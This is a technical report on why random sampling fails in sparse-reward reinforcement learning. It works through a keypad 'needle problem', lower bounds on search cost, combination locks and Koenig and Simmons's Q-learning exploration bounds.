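# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning: why random sampling fails when only one action sequence pays

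## Sparse reward and the needle problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward from its surroundings, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

In many problems, reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every action returns zero. In the extreme case, only one option or sequence of actions earns any reward, and a failed attempt gives no hint of which one it is. In *Doubly-Asynchronous Value Iteration*, Tian, Young and Sutton (2022) compare this case to a needle in a haystack, so this report calls it the needle problem. They expected random sampling to save no computation there, because a program would still have to consider most states and actions before making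 progress. They expected sampling to help when many ways of acting are optimal or nearly so.

### States, actions and values

The standard formal description of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. One example is a program trying to open a door with a ten-key pad that accepts four presses. A state is the situation at one moment, here the digits entered so far. An action is a choice open to the program, here one of the ten keys. The transitions are the rules, possibly random, that determine which state follows each action. The reward is 1 if the door opens after the fourth press and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

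Three numbers describe the size of a problem: the number of states (S), the number of actions (A), and the horizon (H), which is the number of steps in one attempt (usually called an "episode"). For the keypad, A is 10 and H is 4. S is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111, because the pad can show zero, one, two, or three digits when the program chooses its next key.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The random policy makes every action equally likely. The return is the total reward of one attempt, and the usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return. To compare policies one needs to know how much reward lies ahead of each state. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define the value function of a policy π at step h as

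$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \;\middle|\; s_h = s\right],$$

the reward that the policy will collect on average from state s until the end of the attempt. The action-value function, or Q function, written $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same average when the program first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. With the rules in hand, one can compute the best achievable values by working backwards from the last step:

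$$V_h^{*}(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + V_{h+1}^{*}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h = s, a_h = a\right],$$

with a value of zero once the attempt is over.

Suppose the door opens only for the code 2947. Under the random policy, the value of the blank pad is 1/10,000. The Q value of pressing 2 first is 1/1,000, and that of every other first key is 0. A program that had the random policy's exact Q values could therefore open the door on its first try by always pressing the key with the highest one. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) show more generally that when only one sequence is rewarded, the right first action has a Q value of $1/A^{H-1}$ under random play, which is still higher than that of any other first action. But such a small value is hard to estimate from samples, because nearly all of them return zero.

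### Planning and learning

In planning, the program has the rules or a simulator of them, while in learning it must discover the rules by acting. Chess and backgammon are planning problems in this sense, since the rules of the game supply the transitions. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguish the two by which states and actions the program can query. A program with a model can query any state and action in any order, but one without a model must make its next query from the state its last action led to, or go back to the start. Some models return all possible next states with their probabilities, and others return only one next state drawn at random.

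On the keypad, a planner can directly check what pressing 7 does when the display reads 294, but a learner has to reach that display first, and random presses produce it only once in a thousand attempts on average.

The two overlap. Value iteration, a classic method that recomputes the value of every state until the values stop changing, uses a model, as does AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. But both also store a solution meant to cover all states, which Moerland and colleagues treat as the mark of learning, so they classify both as "model-based reinforcement learning". For rare rewards, whether a program has a model seems the more useful distinction, because it determines whether the program has to reach a state before examining it. A model doesn't guarantee that the program will find the reward quickly, though. The planners that Tian and colleagues study can look up any transition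 probability or reward, but they still have to find the right one.

### Four things called sparsity

Suppose two doors have identical keypads. The full-code door opens only for 2947, while the last-digit door opens for any four digits that end in 7. Neither gives any reward before the fourth press. Of the 10,000 possible sequences, one opens the full-code door and 1,000 open the last-digit door, so random pressing succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts at the full-code door and once in ten at the last-digit door. After 100 random attempts at each, a learner will have seen the last-digit door open about ten times, but there is a 99% chance that it will never have seen the full-code door open.

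The literature has no standard terms for this difference. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses "delayed" for rewards that come only at the end of an attempt and "sparse" for rewards that are neither immediate nor delayed, so no problem can be both. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) calls a setting sparse when the reward is zero until a single non-zero reward at the end, which the first paper calls delayed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that authors often confuse the two. At least four separate quantities are involved.

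The simplest measure of sparsity is the share of state-action pairs that give a reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, formalise it as reward density, the number of transitions that give more than the base reward divided by the total number of transitions. A problem has sparse rewards if this ratio is above zero but far below one. They set no threshold, so the definition lets us rank problems by sparsity but not classify them as sparse or dense.

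A drawback of the share is that it depends on how the states are defined. With one state for every possible display, there are 11,110 state-action pairs. One of them pays at the full-code door, and 1,000, or 9%, pay at the last-digit door. But the last-digit door ignores the first three digits, so a program could describe it with just four states, one for each press. That leaves 40 pairs, of which one pays, or 2.5%. The share drops by a factor of more than three, even though the door is exactly as easy to open.

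Delay is the time between an action and the reward it earns. Rajan and colleagues give the example of *Space Invaders*, where a shot earns points only when it reaches the enemy ship, and nothing the player does in between affects those points. Delay is separate from how often reward comes, and according to the credit-assignment survey, delayed outcomes can be very frequent. Delay creates a problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit.

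Molinghen and Lenaerts demonstrated that problem in a small grid world where agents must block lasers for one another to reach an exit. They added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, then delayed that reward by zero to four steps. Reward density was identical in all five versions, but the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner after the crossing. These agents did receive the extra reward and had difficulty learning from it, whereas a learner at the full-code door has no reward to assign credit for.

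Laidlaw and colleagues separate the two difficulties by calculating the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps a program must search exhaustively if it uses random play to judge everything beyond them. When only one sequence earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the whole attempt. When every correct action earns a point but all the points arrive at the end, it stays close to one, just as if the points had come immediately. A half-right attempt still earns something in this delayed example. The last-digit door gives no partial credit, but random pressing still opens it easily.

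Another factor is the number of action sequences that earn the reward. A related term in the survey is "breadth", the number of different histories that lead to the same outcome. Rajan and colleagues' testbed has a similar adjustable setting, but for sequences of states rather than actions. With eight states, two of them terminal, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible three-state sequences without repeats, and a setting of 0.25 rewards 30 of them. Confusingly, they call this setting "reward density", the same term Molinghen and Lenaerts use for a measure that counts single transitions.

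The last quantity is the hit probability, the chance that one attempt drawn from a particular policy earns the reward. For the random policy on either door, it is the number of rewarded sequences divided by $A^H$. For other policies, it can differ from this fraction. A policy that presses each correct key half the time opens the full-code door once in 16 attempts on average, although there is still only one code. A policy that never presses 7 will open neither door. How rare the reward is therefore depends on the policy, and it changes as a learner improves.

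In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) model an agent that makes a series of movements and earns most of its reward by ending close to a target. The model centres on a "hitting probability" (strictly a probability density), which shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the target and the current policy's average endpoint. They distinguish spatial sparsity, where few actions yield high reward, from temporal sparsity, where reward follows only after a whole sequence of actions. Either can occur without the other. In their model, learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions but does not grow with the number of time steps.

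This is good evidence that late reward isn't necessarily hard to find, but the model's assumptions favor long attempts. The end point is the sum of all the movements, so many sequences lead to the same place, and Vastola and Rajan scale the starting policy so that adding steps doesn't spread out its end points more. On the full-code door, by contrast, each extra digit cuts the random policy's hit probability by a factor of ten.

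### Transition structure

None of the four quantities fully describes the transition structure, which is how actions lead from state to state. This includes whether different action sequences reach the same state and whether a program can undo a mistake. Transition structure is separate from the rewards, because either can change without the other changing.

The two doors differ only in which final presses earn a reward. If each possible display is a state, both keypads have identical transitions, because every press adds a digit.

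A lockout version of the four-state last-digit door illustrates the reverse case. In the original, pressing any of the ten keys in the first three states advances to the next state. In the lockout version, only 2, then 9, then 4 advance, and any other key ends the attempt. In both versions, pressing 7 in the fourth state earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward.

| | Last-digit door | Lockout door |
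|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs that pay | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| When the reward arrives | after the fourth press | after the fourth press |
| Keys that lead onward from each of the first three states | 10 | 1 |
| Sequences that pay | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
| Hit probability of the random policy | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The share and the delay are the same in both columns, and the hit probability differs a thousandfold.

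Molinghen and Lenaerts found a milder version of this effect by simulation. They started with a small map of 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal and paid, and disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions, one after another. Each removal raised the reward density, from 3/101 at the start to 3/97 after all four, and so made the reward less sparse by the formal definition. But as the density rose, random exploration over 200,000 steps reached the goal less often. The experiment shows that ranking two problems by density can put them in the wrong order, and that the connections reversed the ranking here. It does not show that density is irrelevant in general, because the density changed by only about 4%.

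Experimenters can design tests that separate the effects of rewards from those of transitions between states. Rajan and colleagues label each setting of their testbed by the part of the MDP it alters. Delay, sequence length and reward density alter the rewards, while the diameter, the greatest distance between two states, alters the transitions. In one set of tests, Tian and colleagues removed the transitions between states altogether. Their problem has a single state and 10,000 actions, each of which ends the attempt. Either one action is rewarded or ten are, so any difference in results between those two cases must come from the rewards.

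Hit probability cannot fully explain why random sampling fails, though it looks like the main cause so far. The lockout door and the full-code door have the same hit probability under random play. At the lockout door, a longer attempt has got further into the code, and a method that tracks attempt length may be able to use this. The full-code door accepts all four digits before staying shut, so all failed attempts last equally long. We need to use the evidence to determine which of these properties makes sampling fail: the share of paying pairs, the delay, the number of paying sequences, the hit probability, or the way the states connect.

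## Counting proofs: the cost of finding one rewarded option

A program that only enters whole codes at the full-code door has N = 10,000 options, of which k = 1 is rewarded. The average number of tries it needs depends on whether it ever repeats a code.

### Random sampling and brute force

Random sampling picks each code without regard to earlier picks, so it may try the same one twice. Every try succeeds with probability k/N. Call the average number of tries E. The program always makes one try, and with probability 1 − k/N it is then back where it began, so

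$$E = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{N}{k}.$$

Brute-force search tests every option once. Suppose it goes through them in shuffled order. The k paying options split the other N − k into k + 1 groups: those before the first paying option, those between one paying option and the next, and those after the last. By symmetry, each group has (N − k)/(k + 1) members on average. The search works through the first group and then makes one more try, so

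$$E = \frac{N-k}{k+1} + 1 = \frac{N+1}{k+1}.$$

For 10,000 codes, the two formulas give these averages. The last two columns show how many tries each method needs for a 95% chance of success.

| Codes that pay | Average, random | Average, brute force | 95% chance, random | 95% chance, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 29,956 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 909 | 2,995 | 2,588 |
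| 100 | 100 | 99 | 299 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 29 |

The ratio between the averages is close to 1 + 1/k. Repeats therefore double the average cost at most, and only in the needle problem. With ten paying codes, random sampling costs just 10% more. (Tian and colleagues' single-state planning experiment compares these same two cases.)

Random sampling can take much longer than its average. After 10,000 tries, brute-force search is certain to have opened the door, but random sampling will still have failed with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Random sampling needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of success, three times the most that brute force can need.

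Still, a factor of two or three is small beside the factor of ten that each extra digit adds to both averages.

### Why no other method does better

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* that using past failures to choose the next option does not help in the needle problem. In their setting, a program submits an option, receives its value, and picks the next option using everything it has seen so far. It may make random choices and do any amount of computation in between, because only the submissions are counted. This covers local search, simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms. If exactly one of N options is rewarded and it could be any of them, the best possible program still needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average in the worst case, the same as brute force.

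Suppose that every code is equally likely to be the right one and that the program makes no random choices. Until it succeeds, every answer is 0, so its next try can't depend on what the code is, and it tries codes in a fixed order. The right code is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the average number of tries is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, and any repeats would only raise it. A program that does make random choices picks one of these fixed orders at random, so its average over all codes can't be lower. There must then be at least one code for which it needs (N + 1)/2 tries or more on average. This last step is an application of Yao's minimax principle, a standard tool for proving limits on randomised algorithms.

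The argument fails if the program has prior information about the code. If the door's owner probably used a birthday, a program that tries dates first will need fewer guesses on average.

Using the answers can also slow the search down. Droste and colleagues describe a "trap" problem in which each option is a string of n zeros and ones. A string's value is the number of ones in it, except that one secret string has a value of 2n. Methods that move towards higher values end up at the string of all ones, and unless the secret string contains many ones, they take much longer to find it than random search would. Brute force still needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 tries on average.

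The bound applies only to programs that must learn by testing options. Finding the shortest routes from one place to every other place in a network is easy for a program that has the map. Droste and colleagues show that it becomes a needle problem when the program can only propose a complete set of routes and receive their total length, and every set but one has infinite length. When the program receives a separate length for each destination, the number of tries it needs grows only linearly. The routes are the same in both versions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the scoring.

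### The same bound for sequences of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a matching result for learning in an MDP. They assume a finite number of states, a fixed horizon H and a fixed starting state, and no randomness: an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and earns the same reward. They define cost as the smallest number of steps after which the learner has at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. Their theorem has two halves:

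- One algorithm solves every such MDP at a cost of at most $H\lceil A^H/2\rceil$ steps.
- For every algorithm, and any A and H, there is some such MDP that costs it at least $H(\lceil A^H/2\rceil - 1)$ steps.

The brackets mean rounding up. For the keypad, the bounds are 20,000 and 19,996 key presses, or 5,000 and 4,999 attempts.

The algorithm in the first half is brute force. It shuffles all $A^H$ action sequences, runs half of them and returns the best one it has run. In a deterministic MDP, some fixed action sequence is optimal, and the algorithm runs such a sequence with a probability of at least 50%.

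For the second half, Laidlaw and colleagues construct $A^H$ different MDPs. In each one, every action sequence leads to its own state, and a single sequence earns a reward of 1 on the last step. Each MDP is a full-code door with a different code. A failed attempt rules out one code and gives no information about the others. After 4,998 failures, the learner must give the same answer whichever untried code opens the door, and that answer can be right for only one of them. It therefore answers correctly for at most 4,999 of the 10,000 doors, less than half.

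All these MDPs have the same transitions, so a learner that knew them beforehand would do no better. A simulator helps only a little, because it saves a planner the first three presses of each attempt but still leaves 10,000 possible final presses to check. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, prove that with two actions and one rewarded end point, the number of simulator calls grows at least in proportion to $2^H$. RL Theory's course notes *Online Planning* extend this to $A^H$ for any number of actions $A$, including for planners that make random choices.

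These worst-case results show that for each algorithm some problem is hard, but most problems could still be easy. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the effective horizon because worst-case results predict learners' performance on real benchmarks so poorly.

### How little a failed try reveals

One can also measure the cost in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Singling out one code among 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A pass-or-fail result with success probability p supplies, on average,

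$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

This peaks at one bit when p is 50%. For the first try at the full-code door, p is 1/10,000, so the value is about 0.0015 bits.

The average of 0.0015 bits per try overstates how much a failure reveals. About nine-tenths of it comes from the small chance of success, which would supply all 13.3 bits at once. A failure only shortens the list from 10,000 codes to 9,999, which gives 0.00014 bits. As the list shrinks, each try provides more information on average, about 0.0027 bits with 5,000 codes left and a full bit with two left. Brute force therefore needs about 5,000 tries on average, fewer than the 9,000 you get by dividing 13.3 by 0.0015.

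Suppose instead that the keypad showed whether the right code was higher or lower than the one entered. The program could halve the list with each try and would finish in at most 14 tries. Droste and colleagues prove that if each try has at most r possible results, and any option could be the unique best, the average number of tries is at least $\lceil\log_r N\rceil - 1$. With pass-or-fail results and 10,000 options, this lower bound is 13. The needle problem takes far more tries than that because one of its two results almost never occurs.

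At the lockout door, the first wrong key ends the attempt, so an attempt that ends at the third key shows that the first two keys were right and the third was wrong. A program that uses this information can work out the digits from left to right. It tries an average of 4.5 wrong keys per digit, so it opens the door in an average of 4 × 4.5 + 1 = 19 tries. The best possible program needs about 5,000 at the full-code door, although the two doors are equally hard for random pressing. The random policy's hit probability therefore determines the expected number of tries for a program that ignores its failures, but not for one that can learn from them. Droste and colleagues analyse the equivalent problem for strings of n zeros and ones, where the score is the number of leading digits that match a secret string. The best method needs about n/2 tries when n is large.

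Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* applies this count to an untrained language model guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Seeing the right token supplies 16.6 bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict on one guess supplies about 0.0002 bits on average. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that even at a 50% success rate, where a verdict carries the most information, a pass-or-fail task that takes over a million tokens yields less than one bit per million tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same comparison and asks why reinforcement learning on language models works at all. Patel's framework suggests it works partly because earlier training on text has already raised the model's success rate above that of a blind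 guess.

### What sampling is good at

Sampling is a poor way to find one special option but a very good way to estimate an average. The second part of RL Theory's *online planning* lectures relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error. If m independent draws have values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − ζ their mean differs from the true average by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\zeta)}{2m}}.$$

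This formula does not depend on N, the number of options. With 1,000 draws, we can be 95% confident that the estimate is within 0.043 of the true average, whether there are 10,000 options or 10 billion.

At the full-code door, 1,000 random tries will most likely all return zero, so the program will estimate the average reward as zero. The true average is 0.0001, so the estimate is very close, but it doesn't help the program open the door.

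Estimating a separate average for each first key doesn't solve this problem. Random attempts that begin with the right key, 2, have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the program needs 693 of them for an even chance of at least one success. Because the right key isn't known in advance, the program also needs 693 attempts for each of the other nine keys. The total is 6,930 attempts, the same number that plain random guessing needs for an even chance of opening the door.

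Exact averages can even rank a wrong action above the right one. Laidlaw and colleagues modify the needle problem so that one wrong first action gives an immediate reward of 3/4 and nothing afterwards. On a keypad with such a decoy key, random play gives the decoy a value of 3/4 and the right first key a value of 1/1,000. Checking every combination of the first three presses and leaving the last to chance raises the right key's value to only 1/10. The program has to search all four presses exhaustively before the right key has the higher value.

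Kearns and colleagues used sampling to estimate averages, which it does well. The look-ahead value of an action includes the average value of the states it may lead to. If an action can lead to a million states, an exact calculation needs a million values. Their planner, called sparse sampling, instead uses a simulator to draw C random next states for each action, then repeats this from each of those states down to a fixed depth H. It can stop there because they assume that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The planner then works backwards, averaging over the sampled states and taking the maximum over the actions.

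The resulting tree has about $(AC)^H$ branches, however many states the problem has. Kearns and colleagues prove that with suitable C and H, the planner's policy is within any chosen margin of optimal from every state. The calculation needs only the average value of the million possible next states, and a small sample estimates that average well even though it may represent the states themselves very poorly.

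The guarantee still requires many samples, however, although the proof shows that the number doesn't grow with the number of states. For a close variant of the planner, RL Theory gives the number of samples per action as roughly $H^7/\delta^2$, leaving out logarithmic factors, where δ is the permitted shortfall in total reward. At a depth of 10 and a shortfall of 0.1, that is a billion samples per action at every branching point.

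Sparse sampling also samples only the next states and still tries every action. On the keypad, each press leads to one display, so there is nothing to average and the tree contains all 10,000 codes. Kearns and colleagues note that without randomness, their planner is ordinary exhaustive look-ahead.

A planner could also sample the actions. Suppose it considers five random keys out of ten at each of the four steps. It then examines 5⁴ = 625 codes, a sixteenth of the total. The chance that the right code is among them is (1/2)⁴, also a sixteenth. Sampling reduces the work and the chance of success by the same factor, so it doesn't make the search more efficient.

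Random sampling works well when the program doesn't need the very best action. For a list of any length, the chance that n random draws all miss the top 1% of options is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. But an option can rank in the top 1% and still bring no reward. At the full-code door, the top 1% consists of the right code and any 99 of the wrong codes, and 299 random tries have only a 3% chance of opening the door.

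Now suppose that the 10,000 options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, in no particular order. The best of 299 random draws then has an average value of about 0.997, compared with 0.03 at the full-code door. In both cases, brute force takes about 5,000 tries on average to find the single best option, but when values are evenly spread, a program can get nearly the full value without finding it.

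Estimated averages become useful under similar conditions. Suppose that half of the codes beginning with 2 open a door, and a tenth of those beginning with 3. If the program makes 47 random attempts with each first key, it has at least a 90% chance, by Hoeffding's inequality, of estimating both shares to within 0.2. Because the shares differ by 0.4, that is accurate enough to rank the keys correctly. At the full-code door, the shares differ by only 0.001, and there is a more than 95% chance that all 47 attempts beginning with 2 fail.

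## Proofs about transition structure: one reward in a tree, a chain and a graph

Like the full-code door, some problems give a reward only at the end of a single route, but their states connect differently from the door's. This difference can reduce the number of tries needed from thousands to a few dozen for a program that uses information from the states along the way. It helps random play only in some cases.

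### The combination lock

Foster and Rakhlin describe a classic example called the combination lock, a chain of H states in which the right action leads to the next state and a wrong action ends the attempt. Only the right action in the last state earns a reward. The lockout door is a combination lock with four steps and ten actions.

Random play succeeds with probability $A^{-H}$, but a learner that works out the keys from left to right rules out one wrong key with every failed attempt. Each of the H states has A − 1 wrong keys, so the learner succeeds after at most

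$$H(A-1)+1$$

attempts. For the lockout door that is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, against 10,000 at the full-code door, a tree that reveals nothing before the end.

The gap widens quickly with length. In Foster and Rakhlin's own lock, which has two actions and 20 steps, random play needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average, while the learner that tracks its progress needs at most 21. They point out that any program that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess the whole sequence at once. This includes ε-greedy, a common method in which a program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes picks at random. Until the first success, all its estimates are zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action over another.

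### Stepping back or starting again

In a lock, every wrong action returns the program to the start. We can see how much this matters by comparing two versions of a row of 21 states, with the start at one end and the only reward at the other, 20 steps away. Each state has two actions, and the correct one moves the program one state forward. The wrong action moves it one state back in the first version and returns it to the start in the second. In both versions, a wrong action in the start state leaves the program where it is. The program keeps moving until it reaches the reward, so we count steps instead of attempts.

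Number the states from 0 to 20. For the step-back version, let $d_k$ be the average number of steps that random play takes to get from state k to state k + 1. It always takes one step. Half the time that step goes backwards, and the program then has to return to state k and try again:

$$d_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{k-1} + d_k\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d_k = d_{k-1} + 2.$$

In the starting state, the program moves forward half the time, so $d_0 = 2$. The 20 stages therefore take 2, 4, 6, ..., 40 steps on average, for a total of 420.

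For the other version, let $t_k$ be the average number of steps from the start until the program first reaches state k. From state k it takes one more step, and half the time it is then back at the start with the whole journey to state k + 1 ahead of it:

$$t_{k+1} = t_k + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t_{k+1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t_{k+1} = 2t_k + 2.$$

Since $t_0 = 0$, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general $t_k = 2^{k+1} - 2$. For k = 20, this is 2,097,150 steps.

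A program that remembers the result of every action and never repeats a known mistake will, at worst, try the wrong action first in all 20 states. In the step-back version, the mistake at the start adds one step and each of the other 19 adds two, one back and one forward again. With the 20 steps of the route itself, the total is 59. In the return-to-start version, the program takes k steps to reach state k and one more to make the mistake there. Over all 20 states this adds up to 210 steps, and the final run brings the total to 230.

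| A wrong action leads to | Random play, average steps | Program that remembers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| the previous state | 420 | 59 |
| the start | 2,097,150 | 230 |

The two rows have the same reward, the same shortest route and the same share of rewarded state-action pairs. Changing where the wrong action leads makes random play take about 5,000 times as long, but it only quadruples the limit for the program with a memory.

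*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows that random play reaches the goal in relatively few steps if, for every state, as many actions lead in as lead out. Mathematicians call such a graph Eulerian. Any map on which every move has a matching reverse move satisfies the condition. In the long run, random play on such a graph uses all the state-action pairs equally often. The step-back row has 41 pairs, if we add one action that leads back from the goal, so random play repeats any particular pair every 41 steps on average. It therefore needs at most 41 steps on average to make the next move of the shortest route. The goal is at most 20 moves away, so random play reaches it in at most 41 × 20 = 820 steps on average. This limit is about twice the true average. For any Eulerian graph, the limit is the number of pairs times the greatest distance to the goal. The return-to-start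 row does not meet the condition, because 20 actions lead into the start state and only two lead out.

Random play can reach the reward in relatively few steps and still be inefficient. Koenig attaches a row of states to a cluster in which every state connects to every other, and random play keeps returning to the cluster. With 11 states in the cluster and ten in the row, his formula gives an average of 1,200 steps. That is nearly three times as many as the plain row takes, but far fewer than two million.

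Random play can take exponentially many steps even when a program can undo any mistake in one step. Koenig's "quicksand" example is a row of states in which the start state has only a forward action, and each state between the two ends has one action that leads one step forward and two that lead one step back. Random play on S states takes an average of $2^{S+1} - 3S - 1$ steps to reach the goal, or 4,194,240 for 21 states. With only one backward action per state, steps in either direction would be equally likely, and the average would be 400. The second backward action makes random play tend to move away from the goal. Koenig's version of the return-to-start row, which also has a single action in the start state, takes an average of $3 \cdot 2^{S-2} - 2$ steps, or 1,572,862 for 21 states, so random play takes even longer on quicksand at this length.

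### Many random walks at once

If one random walk rarely reaches the goal, running many may help. *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model Free Stochastic Simulations* (Garcia, Bermolen and colleagues, 2025) analyses when it does, given a fixed total number of steps. The walks move along a line and tend to drift away from the target, with no barrier to stop them. A walk that has drifted far away will almost certainly never come back, so running it for longer achieves little. Splitting the steps among N walks then multiplies the chance of success by N, provided that each walk still has enough time to reach the target. If the walks are shorter than that, the chance falls exponentially. The paper proves these results in the limit of very distant targets.

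In one example, a walk steps forward with probability 1/3 and back with probability 2/3, as in quicksand, but it can also move back past the start. The few walks that reach a distant target advance on average by one state every three steps, so they take about 60 steps to reach a target 20 states away. With 1,000 steps in total, the paper's formula gives 16 as the best number of walks. But a single walk's chance of ever reaching the target shrinks exponentially with distance. At 20 states it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, roughly one in a million, and running 16 walks in parallel raises it to at most 16 in a million.

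Restarting from a promising position helps far more. Garcia and colleagues also analyse an idealised strategy that does this whenever a walk falls back to the start. In the same example, each state of progress doubles the chance of success, so starting ten states along multiplies it by 1,024. This only works if the program can tell which positions are promising and can return to them. On a row, it can tell from the position itself. At the full-code door, it can't tell whether one display is more promising than another of the same length.

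*Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) instead trains parallel agents to visit as varied a set of states as possible. This also requires a program to keep track of which states it has visited.

### Remembering failures without a reward

Q-learning is a standard learning method that stores an estimated Q value for every state-action pair. When actions have fixed results, the learner can take the action with the highest stored value and then update that value:

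$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where r is the reward it received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that all values start at zero and only reaching the goal earns a reward. Until the first success, every update replaces a zero with a zero. The learner has nothing to base its choices on, so at best it plays at random. Earlier researchers had concluded from this that learning from scratch takes exponential time on problems such as the return-to-start row, unless one adds further machinery to the method.

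Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a much smaller change is enough, with the same transitions and learning rule. The learner can either receive a penalty of 1 for every action, with no discounting, or keep the single reward and start with higher Q values. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) gives tight bounds for Q-learning and for a variant that values each action by its worst possible outcome.

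With the penalty, the stored values change from the first step. In Koenig's return-to-start row, the learner moves from the first state to the second and lowers the value of that action to −1. If it then picks the action that sends it back, that action's value becomes −2, which is −1 for the step plus the start state's −1. The next time it reaches the second state, the other action still has a value of 0, so the learner takes it. A stored value is in effect the negative of an optimistic guess at the distance to the goal. As the learner runs out of untried actions in a region, the values there fall and the region becomes less attractive.

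A short calculation shows why this can't go on for long. Write U(s) for the highest Q value in state s. The learner always takes the action with that value, so a step from s to s′ replaces U(s) with −1 + U(s′) in the table. The sum of the whole table changes by

$$-1 + U(s') - U(s).$$

Add these changes over an entire search. If every action leads to a different state, each state's U appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign as the learner enters and leaves it, and the two cancel. The values at the start of the search and at the goal are both zero. All that remains is −1 for every step, so the number of steps equals the total amount by which the Q values have fallen. No Q value can fall below the true cost of taking its action and then following the shortest route. The search therefore takes at most

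$$\sum_{s,a}\left(1 + \text{distance from } s' \text{ to the goal}\right)$$

steps, where s′ is the state that action a leads to from s, and the sum runs over all pairs outside the goal. For Koenig's 21-state row, the 20 forward actions contribute 210 and the 19 that lead back to the start contribute 21 each, for a total of 609. Random play averages 1,572,862 steps there.

In general, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of state-action pairs times the greatest distance to the goal. If no two actions in a state lead to the same next state, this bound is at most of order S³. No method that starts without knowing the transitions has a better worst case, up to a constant factor. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons construct a graph on which every such method can need (S³ − S)/6 steps, or 1,540 for 21 states. Each state in the graph has an action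 leading back to every earlier state, and an unlucky learner tries all of these before the one that leads forward.

The second option leaves the rewards unchanged, so only the goal gives a reward. γ is below 1, and every Q value outside the goal starts at 1, the highest return any action could have. With γ = 0.9, the first update lowers an action's value to 0.9, and values keep falling as the learner tries all the nearby actions. Koenig shows that a value of $\gamma^k$ corresponds to −1 − k in the version with penalties. If both learners break ties the same way, they take the same route to the goal.

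Koenig describes both changes as ways of making the reward structure denser. The penalty does this by attaching a reward to every action, but because it is the same everywhere, it gives no information about where the goal is. Raising the initial values leaves the reward as sparse as before. Both changes give the learner a record of where it has already searched, and that seems to be what matters, rather than the density of the reward.

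The kind of record an agent keeps also matters. Koenig analyses a method called Edge Counting, which takes the action it has used least often in the current state. (Claude Shannon built this rule into an electronic maze-solving mouse in the late 1940s.) On the return-to-start row, Edge Counting can take 1,572,862 steps, exactly the average for random play. It alternates between the two actions in each state, so half its visits to any state end with a return to the start. Its counts in one state never affect its choices in another, whereas Q-learning's updates carry information from each state to the one before it, so a dead end gradually lowers the value of the actions that lead there.

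Learners can also store a map of where each action leads. On one family of graphs, Koenig and Simmons show that Q-learning with penalties can need 495 steps for 21 states, while a version that takes the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 194. The first figure grows with S³ and the second with S², where S is the number of states.

### Exploring before the reward exists

Koenig and Simmons's bounds apply when each action has a fixed result. The bibliography *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* lists a polynomial bound that Kearns and Singh published in 1998 for a class of MDPs with random transitions. In later work, the agent explores without any reward.

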